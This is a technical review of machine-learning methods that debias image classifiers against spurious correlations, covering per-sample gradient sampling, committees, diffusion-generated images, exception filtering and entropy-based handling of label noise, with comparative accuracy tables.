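In *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient*, Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022) measure how strongly each image would change the biased model. They first train that model with GCE at q = 0.7. Then they compute the length of the cross entropy gradient for every training image, which is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. Finally, they start from the biased model's weights and train the debiased model on batches in which each image's chance of appearing is proportional to the length of its gradient.

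Calculating the full gradient for every image would take a lot of computation, so the method uses only the last layer's gradient. Ignoring that layer's constant terms, the gradient's length is the size of the error in the output probabilities times the size of the image's features. Suppose the biased model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "zero" for a red zero and to "one" for a green zero. The errors have sizes of about 0.01 and 1.4. If the features are equally large, the green zero is sampled about 130 times as often as the red one. If 0.5% of the training images are bias-conflicting, this would raise their share of a batch to about 40%.

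Ahn and colleagues support the rule with a small mathematical example that has one parameter θ and two groups of data points, with losses ½(θ + a)² and ½(θ − a)². If the first group has 99 members and the second has one, ordinary training settles at θ = −0.98a, where the gradients have sizes 0.02a and 1.98a. The rule therefore draws the single member of the second group 99 times as often as each member of the first, and both groups appear equally often. In this example, the rule also minimises a quantity that they use to bound the loss on the least favourable test data. They show experimentally that the rule lowers the same quantity in real networks, but they do not prove that it is optimal there.

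On Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions, gradient sampling reached 96.88% accuracy, compared with 94.56% for feature swapping, 91.35% for LfF and 60.94% for ordinary training. These figures are much higher than in other papers, partly because Ahn and colleagues used a convolutional network and randomly altered the colours, size and rotation of the training images. The random colour changes make Colored MNIST an easier test because they directly weaken the colour shortcut, but the comparison is fair because Ahn and colleagues applied the same changes with every method.

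Gradient sampling had a larger lead on a harder dataset, whose images each combine the digit with a letter, an item of clothing and a Japanese character, all in colour. The seven attributes other than the digit's shape each matched the label in 90% of the images. Ordinary training reached 25.23%, LfF 19.18%, feature swapping 25.75% and gradient sampling 61.38%. On BAR, gradient sampling scored 65.39%, only about two points above ordinary training.

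Training the biased model with cross entropy instead of GCE lowered the debiased model's accuracy from 96.88% to 91.19% on Colored MNIST, and from 61.38% to 46.70% on the dataset with seven biases. GCE helps, but on Colored MNIST the method, unlike LfF, still works without it.

Both Ahn and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also varied q:

| q | Score correction, worst-off group on Waterbirds | Gradient sampling, Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions |
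|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.2% | not tested |
| 0.3 | 88.6% | 89.93% |
| 0.5 | 88.9% | 94.70% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 96.88% |
| 0.8 | 90.7% | not tested |
| 0.9 | 89.4% | 96.79% |

The value q = 0.7 came from experiments with wrong labels, but it is also close to the best value on these two biased datasets, where anything from 0.7 to 0.9 works about equally well. Ahn and colleagues found that a higher q made the biased model rely more on colour. With 5% exceptions, its accuracy on the unbiased test set fell from 53.24% at q = 0.3 to 39.40% at q = 0.9. The debiased model's accuracy stayed near 99% throughout, so a more biased auxiliary model is not always more useful.

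Replacing the gradient with the loss, while keeping the rest of the procedure, reduced accuracy on Colored MNIST from 96.88% to 30.63%. For images that the biased model fits well, the loss is nearly proportional to the size of the output error, so the difference in accuracy must come from the sizes of the features or from badly fitted images. The loss has no upper limit, while the output error cannot exceed about 1.4, so a few extreme images may have dominated the batches. But using the gradient instead of the loss within LfF improved accuracy only from 91.35% to 93.29%. The gradient is evidently much safer than the loss for setting fixed sampling rates, but only slightly better when the weights adapt during training.

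Ahn and colleagues also tested the reversed setting, with colour as the target and the digit as the bias. With 0.5% bias-conflicting images, ordinary training scored 90.33%, LfF 91.16% and gradient sampling 98.92%. The gradients no longer distinguished the bias-conflicting images from the others, but neither method lowered accuracy.

### Votes

All of these methods rely on a single biased model, whose usefulness may depend on luck. Kim, Hwang and colleagues trained such models on CelebA with different learning rates and starting weights in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (2022). The share of bias-conflicting images among a model's errors changed considerably with the learning rate. Even at a fixed learning rate, different starting weights changed this share by up to four percentage points.

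They replace the single model with a committee of 30 or 40 small classifiers and count how many of them get an image right. The weight of an image is

1 / (share of correct members + 0.02).

The weight is 50 if no member is right, 1.9 if half are, and 0.98 if all are.

The members train with plain cross entropy instead of GCE. Each one trains on a different random sample of the training data. For CelebA, each sample contains only 300 of the 162,770 photographs. Most photographs in a sample fit the bias, and a member cannot memorise exceptions outside its sample, so limiting the data serves a similar purpose to GCE.

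After a warm-up, training alternates between the committee and the main classifier. The members are also trained to imitate the main classifier's outputs on images outside their own samples, a technique called knowledge distillation. As the main classifier gets better at the easier exceptions, the members do too, and the weight shifts to the exceptions that are still difficult.

On CelebA hair colour, the committee method reached 87.22% on bias-conflicting images, compared with 81.24% for LfF. On heavy make-up, which is harder to predict, it reached 51.28%, compared with 45.48% for LfF. But Kim and colleagues also changed the encoder that feeds the classifiers. They trained it without labels, by self-supervised learning, and then kept it fixed. The encoder therefore could not learn the link between labels and bias, though it could still encode the bias attribute.

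The new encoder explains most of the improvement on BAR. An ordinary classifier on top of it scored 60.88%, and adding the committee raised this only to 62.03%. LfF reached 48.15% and feature swapping 52.31%, both without that encoder. On CelebA hair colour, the committee itself mattered much more:

| Method, all with the self-supervised encoder | Accuracy for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.5% |
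| One biased classifier, with weight 50 on its errors | 64.1% |
| Committee | 81.3% |
| Committee with distillation | 85.5% |

Moving from one classifier to a committee also changes the weighting formula, so the 17-point difference between them is not purely an effect of voting. In a separate test, however, Kim and colleagues varied only the size of the committee. Accuracy was lowest with one member and rose until there were about 40. They did not test GCE-trained members, so we don't know whether voting would help a GCE-trained biased model as much.

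### New images

Swapped features and blended images can only recombine what is already in the training set. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models*, generate entirely new images. Their method, DiffuBias, has five steps:

1. Train a biased classifier with GCE at q = 0.7.
2. Select the 100 training images with the highest losses.
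3. Have a captioning model, which combines an image encoder with a language model, write three descriptions of each image.
4. Discard descriptions that contain none of the most frequent words, and give the rest to a diffusion model, which generates images from text.
5. Train the final classifier on the original and generated images together.

The captions for BAR include a man climbing an ice wall instead of the usual rock wall. The captioning and diffusion models are pretrained, so only the classifiers need training.

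With 1% exceptions, DiffuBias had mixed results:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | DiffuBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFFHQ | 60.96% | 69.89% | 79.48% |
| Dogs & Cats | 48.06% | 71.72% | 84.17% |
| BAR | 70.55% | 69.92% | 74.35% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 25.82% | 33.57% | 30.82% |

In the Dogs & Cats photographs, most dogs have light fur and most cats have dark fur. DiffuBias does well on this dataset because a caption can easily mention a yellow cat. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the captions often named the object but not the type of damage, so the new images did not reliably break the correlation. Ko and colleagues also blame the detail lost in shrinking the generated images to 32 by 32 pixels.

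The selection step cannot work as described on the 1% version of BAR. That dataset contains only 14 bias-conflicting images, so at least 86 of the 100 selected images must be bias-aligned. Some of the faces generated for BFFHQ did not match their labels, and one showed an old man in a suit, a typical bias-aligned image. Ko and colleagues suspect that errors in the selection step caused this.

The only ablation removed the text filter. Without it, accuracy on BAR fell to 66.43%, below ordinary training, because many generated images showed a place with nobody performing the action. On BFFHQ, accuracy rose slightly, to 80.67%. No experiment replaced GCE with another loss or generated images from captions of randomly chosen photographs. The generator was pretrained on a vast number of outside images, so some of the gain may come from this extra data and not from the biased classifier's choice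 of examples.

*DiffInject* (2024) also selects the training images with the highest losses and uses a diffusion model to transfer their features to new images, although Ko and colleagues believe that DiffuBias is the first debiasing method to use a diffusion model. An older method, *A2 Adaptive Augmentation for Effectively Mitigating Dataset Bias* (2022), trains its own image generator on bias-aligned images and then adapts it to a few extracted exceptions. On BFFHQ with 1% exceptions, it scored 78.98% in Ko and colleagues' comparison, almost the same as DiffuBias. AmpliBias, which also trains its own generator, scored 81.80%.

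Synthesised examples can also help when the whole dataset is small. In *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-Based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, Arora and Mazumder (2024) used only a tenth of one version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, with 5% exceptions. Their method was about nine points more accurate than LfF and about eight points more accurate than feature swapping.

### What the methods require

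| Method | Loss of the biased model | Networks to train | Order of training | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature swapping | GCE | two encoders, two classifiers | together | none |
| Focal-style weight with decoder | GCE | two encoders, two classifiers, one decoder | together | only the decoder, to display the bias |
| Score correction | GCE, q = 0.7 or 0.8 | two | together | none |
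| Gradient sampling | GCE, q = 0.7 | two, the second starting from the first | one after the other | none |
| Committee | cross entropy | one encoder, 30 or 40 small classifiers, one main classifier | encoder first, then a warm-up, then in turn | none |
| DiffuBias | GCE, q = 0.7 | two | one after the other, with captioning and generation between | pretrained |

Of these methods, score correction is the closest to LfF. It keeps the two networks and the single training run, but replaces the weight with a term added to the scores. Blending images is optional.

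Ahn and colleagues timed four methods on Colored MNIST. Ordinary training took 15 minutes, LfF 22, feature swapping 23 and gradient sampling 34. Computing the gradients took less than a minute and a half of the 34 minutes, and training two networks in succession took most of the rest. Recomputing the gradients after every epoch extended the run to almost three hours and lowered accuracy from 96.88% to 92.19%.

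The committee's classifiers are small, with only two layers each, but Kim and colleagues note that self-supervised training of the encoder usually takes longer than training with labels. For BFFHQ, DiffuBias needed three hours on one high-end graphics processor to produce as many new images as there were bias-aligned ones. Training and running the generator took more than 10 hours for AmpliBias and more than 35 hours for *A2 Adaptive Augmentation*. A pretrained generator saves this time only if it can produce the right kind of image, and Ko and colleagues expect difficulties with medical images.

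Most of this overhead ends with training. But with feature swapping, the final classifier takes both lists of features as input, so both encoders have to process every new image.

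## When the biased model learns the exceptions too

Most methods built on GCE need the biased model to keep getting the exceptions in the training set wrong. In the coloured-digit example, LfF gives a green zero a weight of 0.90 while the biased model gets it wrong. If the biased model later assigns the label "zero" a probability of 0.99, the weight falls to 0.02, the same as for a red zero.

The biased model can learn an exception such as the green zero by memorising that image, or by learning enough about shape to recognise zeros in any colour. Accuracy on new images reveals only the second. A network can memorise every exception in the training set and still fail on every new one, so a biased model that looks perfectly biased on a test set may be useless for finding the exceptions it was trained on.

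### Conflicting reports about GCE

Nam and colleagues told a reviewer that a GCE-trained model does not need early stopping because it remembers the easy examples even late in training. They cited a plot of accuracy during training, in which the biased model stayed close to random guessing on bias-conflicting images. The plot probably shows accuracy on test images, since the ordinary network's curve ends near its accuracy on bias-conflicting test images. If so, it cannot rule out that the biased model memorised the bias-conflicting training images.

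In *Echoes*, Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) trained one network with CE and another with GCE for 30 epochs and measured their errors on the training images. On CelebA, the networks classified whether a person was smiling, and the bias attributes were gender and age. On UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures, they distinguished city cars from country cars, and the bias attributes were the background and an object placed near the car. The error rate on bias-conflicting training images fell during training on both datasets and with both losses.

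In *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024) chose GCE because they expected it to prevent memorisation however long the network trained. After 100 epochs, they could still pick out many exceptions from the features of a GCE-trained network, which supports their view. But they did not repeat the experiment with CE, so it is unclear how much the loss contributed to this result.

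| | Nam and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Pastore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Colored MNIST | CelebA and UrbanCars | Corrupted CIFAR-10; BFFHQ |
| Network | three hidden layers of 100 units | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Training steps with GCE | about 23,000 | about 950 | about 20,000; 9,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.001; 0.00001 |
| Reported behaviour | stays biased | learns the exceptions | stays biased |

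Training length does not explain the disagreement, because Hu and colleagues trained for the fewest steps. Network size does not explain it either, because Pastore and colleagues also used ResNet-18. Their very low learning rate may have limited memorisation on BFFHQ, but on Corrupted CIFAR-10 they used a higher rate than Hu and colleagues.

The data are a more likely cause. In Hu and colleagues' training sets, each bias holds for 95% of the images. If the two biases are independent, almost 10% of the images go against at least one of them, compared with 5% or less in the other experiments. The target also seems to have been fairly easy to learn. On new CelebA photographs that went against the biases, the GCE-trained network classified 68.4% correctly and the CE-trained network 68.5%, so both had learned a good deal about smiles.

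GCE also suppresses the exceptions less when the bias attribute is hard to recognise. With q = 0.7, it cuts an exception's weight to 4% of its weight under CE if the network gives the label a probability of 0.01, but only to 32% if the probability is 0.2. A network is likely to be less certain about age than about the colour of a digit, so the exceptions keep more influence. Hu and colleagues do not state which q they used, and a small value would make GCE behave almost like CE.

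Lee and colleagues' paper on amplifying bias gives the best evidence that the dataset matters. They trained LfF's biased model with GCE on four datasets, each with 1% exceptions, and measured its accuracy at the end of training.

| Dataset | Test images | Accuracy using only the bias | GCE-trained biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | unbiased | about 10% | 15.0% |
| Dogs & Cats | bias-conflicting | 0% | 36.3% |
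| BFFHQ | bias-conflicting | 0% | 55.8% |
| BAR | bias-conflicting | 0% | 69.1% |

The biased model relied almost entirely on colour to classify the digits, but on BAR it recognised 69.1% of actions in unusual places. The best accuracies of an ordinary network and LfF's debiased model were about the same, at 70.55% and 70.16%. The errors of such a "biased" model contain little information about the bias. BAR was the only one of the four datasets on which the networks started from pretrained weights, which may have made the actions about as easy to learn as the places.

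On Colored MNIST, by contrast, the biased model trained with GCE evidently failed to learn the whole colour rule in some runs. Its accuracy on digits with mostly the usual colours averaged only 88.4%, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points over five runs. GCE gives little weight to images the network gets wrong, and early in training these may include every image of a particular digit.

### Removing exceptions from the biased model's data

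Lee and colleagues compared LfF's usual biased model with one they trained on true bias labels, which they treated as perfectly biased. On both Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, the model trained on bias labels was less accurate on unbiased test images. It also led to higher weights for the exceptions, and the debiased model trained with those weights was more accurate. GCE therefore leaves room for improvement even on Colored MNIST, where the biased model learns little about shape.

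They then removed images from the biased model's training set, while the debiased model continued to train on the full set. The biased model used CE in this experiment. The last row of the table is standard LfF, with GCE and no images removed.

| Bias-aligned images kept | Exceptions kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
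| 100% | 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.75% | 75.88% | 63.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21% | 69.12% | 60.78% |
| 100%, with GCE | 100% | 76.81% | 69.24% | 71.72% |

Removing 80% of the exceptions raised the debiased model's accuracy on Colored MNIST by 23 points. With those exceptions removed, CE did better than GCE with all the exceptions, by 5 to 10 points depending on the dataset. Removing bias-aligned images did harm, because the biased model needs them to learn the shortcut.

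Keeping 20% of both kinds of image leaves the share of exceptions at 1%, but gave better results than training the CE model on all the images. As with the small samples in Kim and colleagues' committee, the biased model cannot memorise an image it never trains on.

Lee and colleagues needed bias labels to choose which images to remove in this experiment. Their method, BiasEnsemble, makes the choice without them:

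1. Train five networks with GCE for 1,000 steps each, starting from different random weights.
2. For each network, flag every image whose target probability is below 0.99.
3. Remove the images that at least three of the five networks flag.
4. Train the biased model with CE on the remaining images, and use its losses to weight all the images for the debiased model.

GCE now serves only to find the exceptions, but it is still important for that. When Lee and colleagues trained the five detectors with CE instead of GCE, final accuracy fell from 75.08% to 70.90% on BFFHQ and from 81.52% to 71.84% on Dogs & Cats. The Dogs & Cats result is almost the same as LfF's without any filtering.

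Several detectors work better than one because a bias such as gender consists of many visual cues. Heat maps showed that one detector relied mostly on the lips and another on the eyebrows and eyes. Accuracy on Dogs & Cats rose from 76.98% with one detector to 81.52% with five, and the standard deviation fell from 6.6 points to 1.1.

Averaging several biased models is not a substitute for removing images from their training data. When Lee and colleagues used the average prediction of five biased models in LfF, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 76.81% to 66.73%. All five models still trained on the exceptions, and their accuracy on unbiased test images rose as training continued.

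With 1% exceptions, the full method had these results:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | LfF with BiasEnsemble | Bias-aligned images kept | Exceptions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.14% | 76.81% | 81.17% | 99.96% | 1.4% |
| BFFHQ | 60.96% | 69.24% | 75.08% | 92.2% | 24.4% |
| Dogs & Cats | 48.06% | 71.72% | 81.52% | 88.6% | 9.5% |
| BAR | 70.55% | 70.16% | 73.36% | 98.4% | 51.4% |

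The detectors add 5,000 steps to a run of 50,000. Giving LfF the same number of extra steps raised its accuracy by at most about three points on any dataset, so longer training doesn't account for the gains. The filter also raised the accuracy of feature swapping, from 66.00% to 73.48% on BFFHQ and from 65.74% to 80.74% on Dogs & Cats.

The filter also helped when exceptions were more common. On BFFHQ with 5% exceptions, LfF scored 79.80%, below ordinary training at 82.88%, but adding BiasEnsemble raised LfF's score to 85.48%. Some of the harm LfF does on such data must therefore come from its biased model learning the exceptions.

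On BAR, about seven of the 14 exceptions remained after filtering. A stricter rule, which keeps an image only if all five detectors accept it, left one on average. (The paper states this rule in reverse, but its figures fit only this version.) The stricter rule also removed over a third of the bias-aligned images, and accuracy fell from 73.36% to 71.84%. On BFFHQ, it removed 43% of the bias-aligned images, and accuracy fell from 75.08% to 70.00%.

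### Weights that only shrink

Hu and colleagues keep every image in the biased model's training set but gradually reduce the influence of those it gets wrong. Each image starts with a weight of 1. After every epoch, their method, Echoes, halves the weights of the misclassified images, and the biased model continues training with CE. Echoes doesn't halve weights in a class while the model's error rate on that class is above a threshold (30% on UrbanCars and 50% on the other datasets), because the model may not yet have learned the shortcut for that class.

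In Echoes, an image has 3% of its original weight after the model gets it wrong five times, and 0.1% after ten. Echoes never restores lost weight, so an exception that the model happens to get right once does not regain its influence. Under GCE, an image's weight recovers as soon as the model gives its target label a higher probability.

The debiased model trains at the same time, weighting each image by one divided by its weight in the biased model's training. An image with ten mistakes counts 1,024 times as much as one with none, before a correction that gives each class the same total weight.

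With Echoes, the biased model's error rate on bias-conflicting training images stayed high throughout training. On bias-conflicting test images, its accuracy was much closer to that of a GCE-trained model, at 65.5% compared with 68.4% for GCE on CelebA, and 45.3% compared with 49.9% on UrbanCars. Echoes therefore seems to prevent memorisation more than it prevents learning of the target attribute.

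The next table gives accuracy averaged over all groups, followed by accuracy for the group where it is lowest. The first three tasks use CelebA, and exceptions make up 1% of the BFFHQ training set.

| Task | Ordinary training | LfF | Echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 76.0% / 36.0% | 75.0% / 35.5% | 69.5% / 58.7% |
| Narrow eyes | 60.6% / 13.1% | 61.2% / 14.7% | 62.1% / 48.3% |
| Arched eyebrows | 61.9% / 9.6% | 60.8% / 14.9% | 58.0% / 35.5% |
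| UrbanCars | 60.6% / 19.2% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 63.2% / 48.5% |
| BFFHQ | 74.4% / 40.4% | 73.5% / 30.0% | 70.9% / 52.0% |

Echoes improved on LfF by 13 to 34 points for the worst-off group, but its average accuracy was lower on four of the five tasks. The image weights may partly explain the lower averages. An image that the biased model has gotten wrong 20 times counts about a million times as much as one it always gets right, so a small number of images can dominate training. Echoes also changes both the biased model and the weighting formula, and these results do not show how much each change contributed.

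### Looking for unusual features

Pastore and colleagues look for exceptions in the features of the GCE-trained model. Bias-aligned images of a class share both the target and the bias attribute, so their features should lie close together. For example, a red zero's features should resemble those of other red zeros, while a green zero's should differ.

For each class, their method fits an anomaly detector to the features of the images that the GCE model classifies correctly. The detector, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the typical examples and scores every image by its position relative to that boundary. The method then uses the number of correctly classified images to set a threshold for each class. The method therefore still depends partly on the GCE model's errors.

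Adjusting the detector's threshold was essential. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% exceptions, the default threshold gave 37.88% accuracy, slightly below the 39.88% from ordinary training, while the adjusted threshold gave 50.48%. Using one detector for all classes lowered accuracy on bias-conflicting BFFHQ faces from 68.33% to 59.70%.

Pastore and colleagues measure detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are exceptions with the share of exceptions found. A perfect detector scores 1. Their detector scored 0.81 on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% exceptions and 0.68 with 0.5%. BiaSwap, an earlier method that uses a GCE-trained model's predictions and confidence, scored 0.72 and 0.63. On BFFHQ, their detector scored 0.75 and BiaSwap scored 0.68. Features seem to reveal some exceptions that the predictions miss.

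The method debiases an ordinarily trained network by fine-tuning it on batches with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged images, then adding three altered copies of each flagged image. When fine-tuning started from the GCE-trained network instead, accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 fell from 50.48% to 38.35%, because that network's reliance on the bias was harder to undo.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | Anomaly detection |
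|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% exceptions | 21.43% | 28.81% | 27.26% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% exceptions | 30.37% | 40.66% | 41.27% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% exceptions | 39.88% | 50.72% | 50.48% |
| BAR | 58.00% | 62.98% | 69.83% |
| BFFHQ, bias-conflicting | 60.13% | 62.97% | 68.33% |
| Waterbirds, bias-conflicting | 84.31% | 75.20% | 89.43% |

Despite better detection, the method did not outperform LfF on Corrupted CIFAR-10. When true bias labels replaced the detector, the same fine-tuning reached 35.98% accuracy at 0.5% exceptions, so detection mistakes lowered accuracy by about nine points. The method did better on photographs, although on Waterbirds LfF had the highest accuracy over all test images, at 97.50% compared with 93.52%.

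Pastore and colleagues also kept their fine-tuning but used Just Train Twice to find the exceptions, which it takes to be the errors of an ordinary network after brief training. Accuracy fell by 7 points on both BFFHQ and BAR, and by 1.5 on Waterbirds. This comparison shows the value of the detection step as a whole, but it can't separate the effects of the loss, the length of training and the way of finding exceptions, because all three changed together.

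### Training only on generated images

*Diffusing DeBias* prevents the biased model from memorising the real exceptions by training it only on generated images. The method first trains a diffusion model on the biased dataset. Nearly all the training images of a class fit the bias, so most of the generated images do too. The biased model then trains with ordinary CE on 1,000 generated images per class.

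One version of the method uses the frozen model's losses in LfF's weighting formula, so the losses on the exceptions cannot shrink. A second version uses the biased model's errors as group labels for group DRO.

| Dataset | LfF | LfF's weights, generated images | Group DRO, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-off group | 78.00% | 91.56% | 90.81% |
| BAR | 62.98% | 72.81% | 70.40% |
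| BFFHQ, bias-conflicting | 62.97% | 70.93% | 74.67% |

On Waterbirds, both versions came within a point of group DRO with true bias labels, which reached 91.40%. On BFFHQ, they also did better than anomaly detection, at 68.33%.

The comparison with LfF does not isolate the effect of using generated images instead of GCE. The new biased model is a pretrained DenseNet-121, and the LfF figures for BAR come from the 2020 experiments. BAR's original training set also has no bias-conflicting images, so the gain there cannot come from keeping the biased model from memorising them.

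The biased model correctly sorted 89% of the Waterbirds training images and 96% of the BFFHQ images into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting groups. High accuracy means little here, because only 96 of the 19,200 BFFHQ images are bias-conflicting, and labelling every image bias-aligned would be 99.5% accurate. If 96% is the share of all images sorted correctly, the model put about 770 in the wrong group, eight times the number of bias-conflicting images.

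To limit these false alarms, the group DRO version counts a misclassified image as an exception only if its loss is more than three standard deviations above the average. On BFFHQ, this filter raised accuracy from 71.40% to 74.67%. On Waterbirds, where exceptions are ten times as common, it added only half a percentage point.

Training the generator on BFFHQ took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, even with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The generated images may also be worse when the dataset is very small. The biased model needs only a modest number of images, though. With 100 per class, the group DRO version still reached 86.25% accuracy for the worst-off group on Waterbirds.

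### Stopping after one epoch

The easiest remedy is to stop training the biased model before it learns the exceptions. Hu and colleagues give two reasons why this may not work. First, choosing when to stop usually requires a validation set with known exceptions, which isn't available when nobody has labelled the bias. Second, if training stops after an epoch or two, the model may not have learned the shortcut properly. Even a small error rate on bias-aligned images then produces many false exceptions. In a set of 10,000 images with 100 real exceptions, a 2% error rate on the other 9,900 adds 198 false ones, almost twice the number of real ones.

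*Bias In, Bias Out?* nevertheless got good results with a biased model trained by ordinary CE for a single epoch. The method debiases a trained network by switching off some of its units without changing the remaining weights. It chooses the units so that the network does well on exceptions and its features contain less information about the bias. Choosing them this way requires a bias label for every image. When there are no bias labels, the method uses the class predicted by the one-epoch model instead.

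The table gives results on BiasedMNIST, a set of digits with coloured backgrounds.

| Exceptions in training | Ordinary training | LfF | Labels from the one-epoch model | True bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.9% | 95.1% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| 0.5% | 75.1% | 90.3% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 0.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

The one-epoch model's labels were almost as useful as the true ones. When 0.3% of examples were exceptions, the method was far more accurate than LfF, but it also debiases differently, so the biased model alone doesn't explain the gap.

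The one-epoch labels raised accuracy on CelebA hair colour from 76.5% to 87.5%. True labels gave 89.7%, and LfF gave 84.2%. The 87.5% is an average over the three best runs, and it relies on a validation set to choose among versions of the reduced network. Taking the last version instead gave 85.1%, 0.9 points above LfF.

These results are easier to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' objections if we count training in steps instead of epochs. At the batch sizes used for the main networks, an epoch is about 600 steps on BiasedMNIST and 640 on the full CelebA training set. On Hu and colleagues' 8,000-image sets, an epoch is only about 30 steps, which may be too few to learn the shortcut. But the choice of loss can still matter when training is brief. Lee and colleagues trained their detectors for 1,000 steps, and GCE still found the exceptions much better than CE on Dogs & Cats.

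## When a hard example is a wrong label

Even a biased model that never learns the exceptions can mislead the debiased one, because it fails on mislabelled images as well as bias-conflicting ones. Zhang and Sabuncu treat a low target probability as a sign of a wrong label, whereas LfF treats it as a sign of a bias-conflicting sample. One reviewer of the paper by Nam and colleagues found it odd to build a biased model with a loss designed to prevent overfitting, but in both settings GCE gives less weight to images that the network doesn't fit. The conflict arises only afterwards, when LfF gives those images the most weight in training the debiased model.

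### Two red images labelled "seven"

Suppose most red digits are zeros, and two red images are labelled "seven". One shows a seven, so it is bias-conflicting. The other shows a zero, so its label is wrong. A biased model that uses only colour gives both images the same probabilities, so it has the same loss on both. LfF's relative difficulty score, W, can therefore differ between them only through the debiased model's loss. The table assumes that the biased model gives "seven" a probability of 0.01.

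| Debiased model | Real seven: target probability | Real seven: W | Mislabelled zero: target probability | Mislabelled zero: W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning shape | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| After learning some shape | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| After memorising both labels | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, the mislabelled zero has a lower weight than the real seven but a stronger pull on the debiased model. The pull, W × (1 − target probability), is 0.58 for the zero and 0.36 for the seven.

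Wrong labels can also greatly outnumber the exceptions. If a dataset has 54,000 digits, 1% of them bias-conflicting, and 10% of the labels are replaced with random ones, a tenth of the replacements will happen to be correct. That leaves about 4,860 wrong labels and only about 490 correctly labelled exceptions. Even if a biased model followed the colour rule perfectly, most of the examples it got wrong would be mislabelled.

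### Debiasing methods on noisy data

*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) tested this combination of bias and label noise. Ahn and Yun ran the published code for LfF and feature swapping on Colored MNIST, and for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, changing only some of the training labels. As the noise rate rose, all three methods came to perform worse than ordinary training.

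Plots of the scores that each method uses to choose or weight images showed overlap between correctly labelled exceptions, mislabelled bias-aligned images and mislabelled exceptions. No threshold on these scores could therefore separate the useful images from the mislabelled ones.

Ahn and Yun applied several existing denoising methods, which discard or correct suspicious labels, to data with almost 5,000 wrong labels. Most of the methods removed nearly all of the wrong labels, but also many of the correctly labelled exceptions. When the researchers multiplied the loss on every exception by 50, the same methods could remove wrong labels while keeping the exceptions. This experiment required knowing which images were exceptions, but it suggested emphasising the exceptions before dealing with the noise.

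### Using entropy instead of loss

Ahn and Yun use a score that ignores the label, the entropy of the prediction, to emphasise exceptions without emphasising wrong labels. The entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over all the classes. It is low when the network is confident in one class and high when it spreads its probability over several.

If the biased model gives "zero" a probability of 0.99 for a red zero and splits the rest equally among the other digits, the entropy is 0.08. It is still 0.08 if the image is mislabelled "seven". A red seven has the colour typical of zeros but the shape of a seven. If the model gives "zero" and "seven" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69, about nine times as high.

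Their method, DENEB, has three steps:

1. Train a biased model with cross entropy on all the images for five or ten epochs. After that, at the start of each epoch, fit a mixture of bell curves to the losses and continue training only on images that probably belong to the low-loss group. These should be mostly bias-aligned images with correct labels.
2. Compute the entropy of the biased model's prediction for every image, and make the image's chance of appearing in a batch proportional to it.
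3. Train the final model on these batches with a denoising method. GCE worked best.

The final model is therefore also trained with GCE, this time for its original purpose of limiting the effect of wrong labels. The batches contain more exceptions, so the network is more likely to learn shape from them, and GCE then mainly downweights the mislabeled examples.

Using entropy this way requires a different kind of biased model from the one that suits LfF. A model that used only colour would give a red seven and a red zero the same prediction, and so the same entropy. Entropy can identify the seven only if the biased model also responds to its shape. Ahn and Yun found that entropies from a GCE-trained network with q = 0.7 did separate exceptions from bias-aligned images, whether or not the labels were correct, so the network still responded somewhat to shape.

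The next table gives their main results on unbiased test sets. Each column heading gives the share of exceptions, then the share of labels replaced at random. "GCE alone" means a single network trained with GCE.

| Method | Colored MNIST, 1% / 10% | Colored MNIST, 5% / 50% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% / 10% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.24% | 70.13% | 25.43% | 31.86% |
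| LfF | 29.87% | 57.97% | 24.51% | 29.68% |
| Feature swapping | 31.49% | 69.20% | 22.52% | 28.35% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.24% | 77.16% | 23.75% | 24.52% |
| GCE alone | 19.52% | 73.45% | 24.96% | 30.72% |
| DENEB | 91.81% | 94.55% | 26.05% | 35.32% |

GCE alone had the lowest accuracy of these methods on Colored MNIST with 1% exceptions, about 20 points below ordinary training. It treated the exceptions as noise. Just Train Twice was the only older debiasing method in the table to beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST, and it did so at both noise levels.

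DENEB beat ordinary training by more than 50 points on Colored MNIST with 1% exceptions, but by less than one point on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Objects are much harder to learn than digits, so a biased model may not respond to them strongly enough for its entropy to show which examples are exceptions.

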